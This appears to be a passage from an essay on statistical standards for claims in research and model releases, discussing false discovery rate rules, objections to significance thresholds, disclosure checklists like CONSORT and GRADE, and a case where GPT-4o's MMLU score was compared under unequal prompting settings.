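The most practical objection to an FDR rule is that editors can't verify the list of comparisons. An author can leave out failures, or add easy wins that help weak claims pass. Leaving out failures also defeats the 0.05 threshold, as the example of 27 variants shows, but an FDR rule at least requires the editor to ask how many comparisons were made, while the 0.05 threshold gives the reader no reason to ask. Adding easy wins is a problem for FDR control in particular, and a journal can limit it by fixing the benchmarks for each kind of claim, or by using Holm's procedure for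 short tables.

Some critics oppose all thresholds. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* argues that scientists should give up accept-or-reject decisions and rely on cumulative evidence from several independent studies. An FDR limit is still a threshold, and a claim that barely fails BH is hardly weaker than one that barely passes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* says that thresholds with suitable corrections help doctors and regulators, who "must make decisions about which treatment to use". They also help a laboratory that has to choose which changes to put into its next model. A journal is under less pressure to decide, since it can print an estimate with its interval and let readers wait for more evidence.

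Oh argues that authors who describe their results cautiously are at a disadvantage when others make bold claims, so venues have to set the rule for everyone. Medicine did this with CONSORT, a checklist of what authors must disclose about a clinical trial, and GRADE, a system that rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Similar rules could work for conference papers, but they would not affect release posts, which companies publish themselves, unless customers or benchmark maintainers demanded the same information.

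FDR control also does not correct for unfair comparisons. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Chan found that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while the models it was compared with had not. When tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%, and its lead over Claude 3 Opus fell from 1.9 points to 0.4. A journal that adopts any of these error rules would also have to require the same settings for every system in a table.
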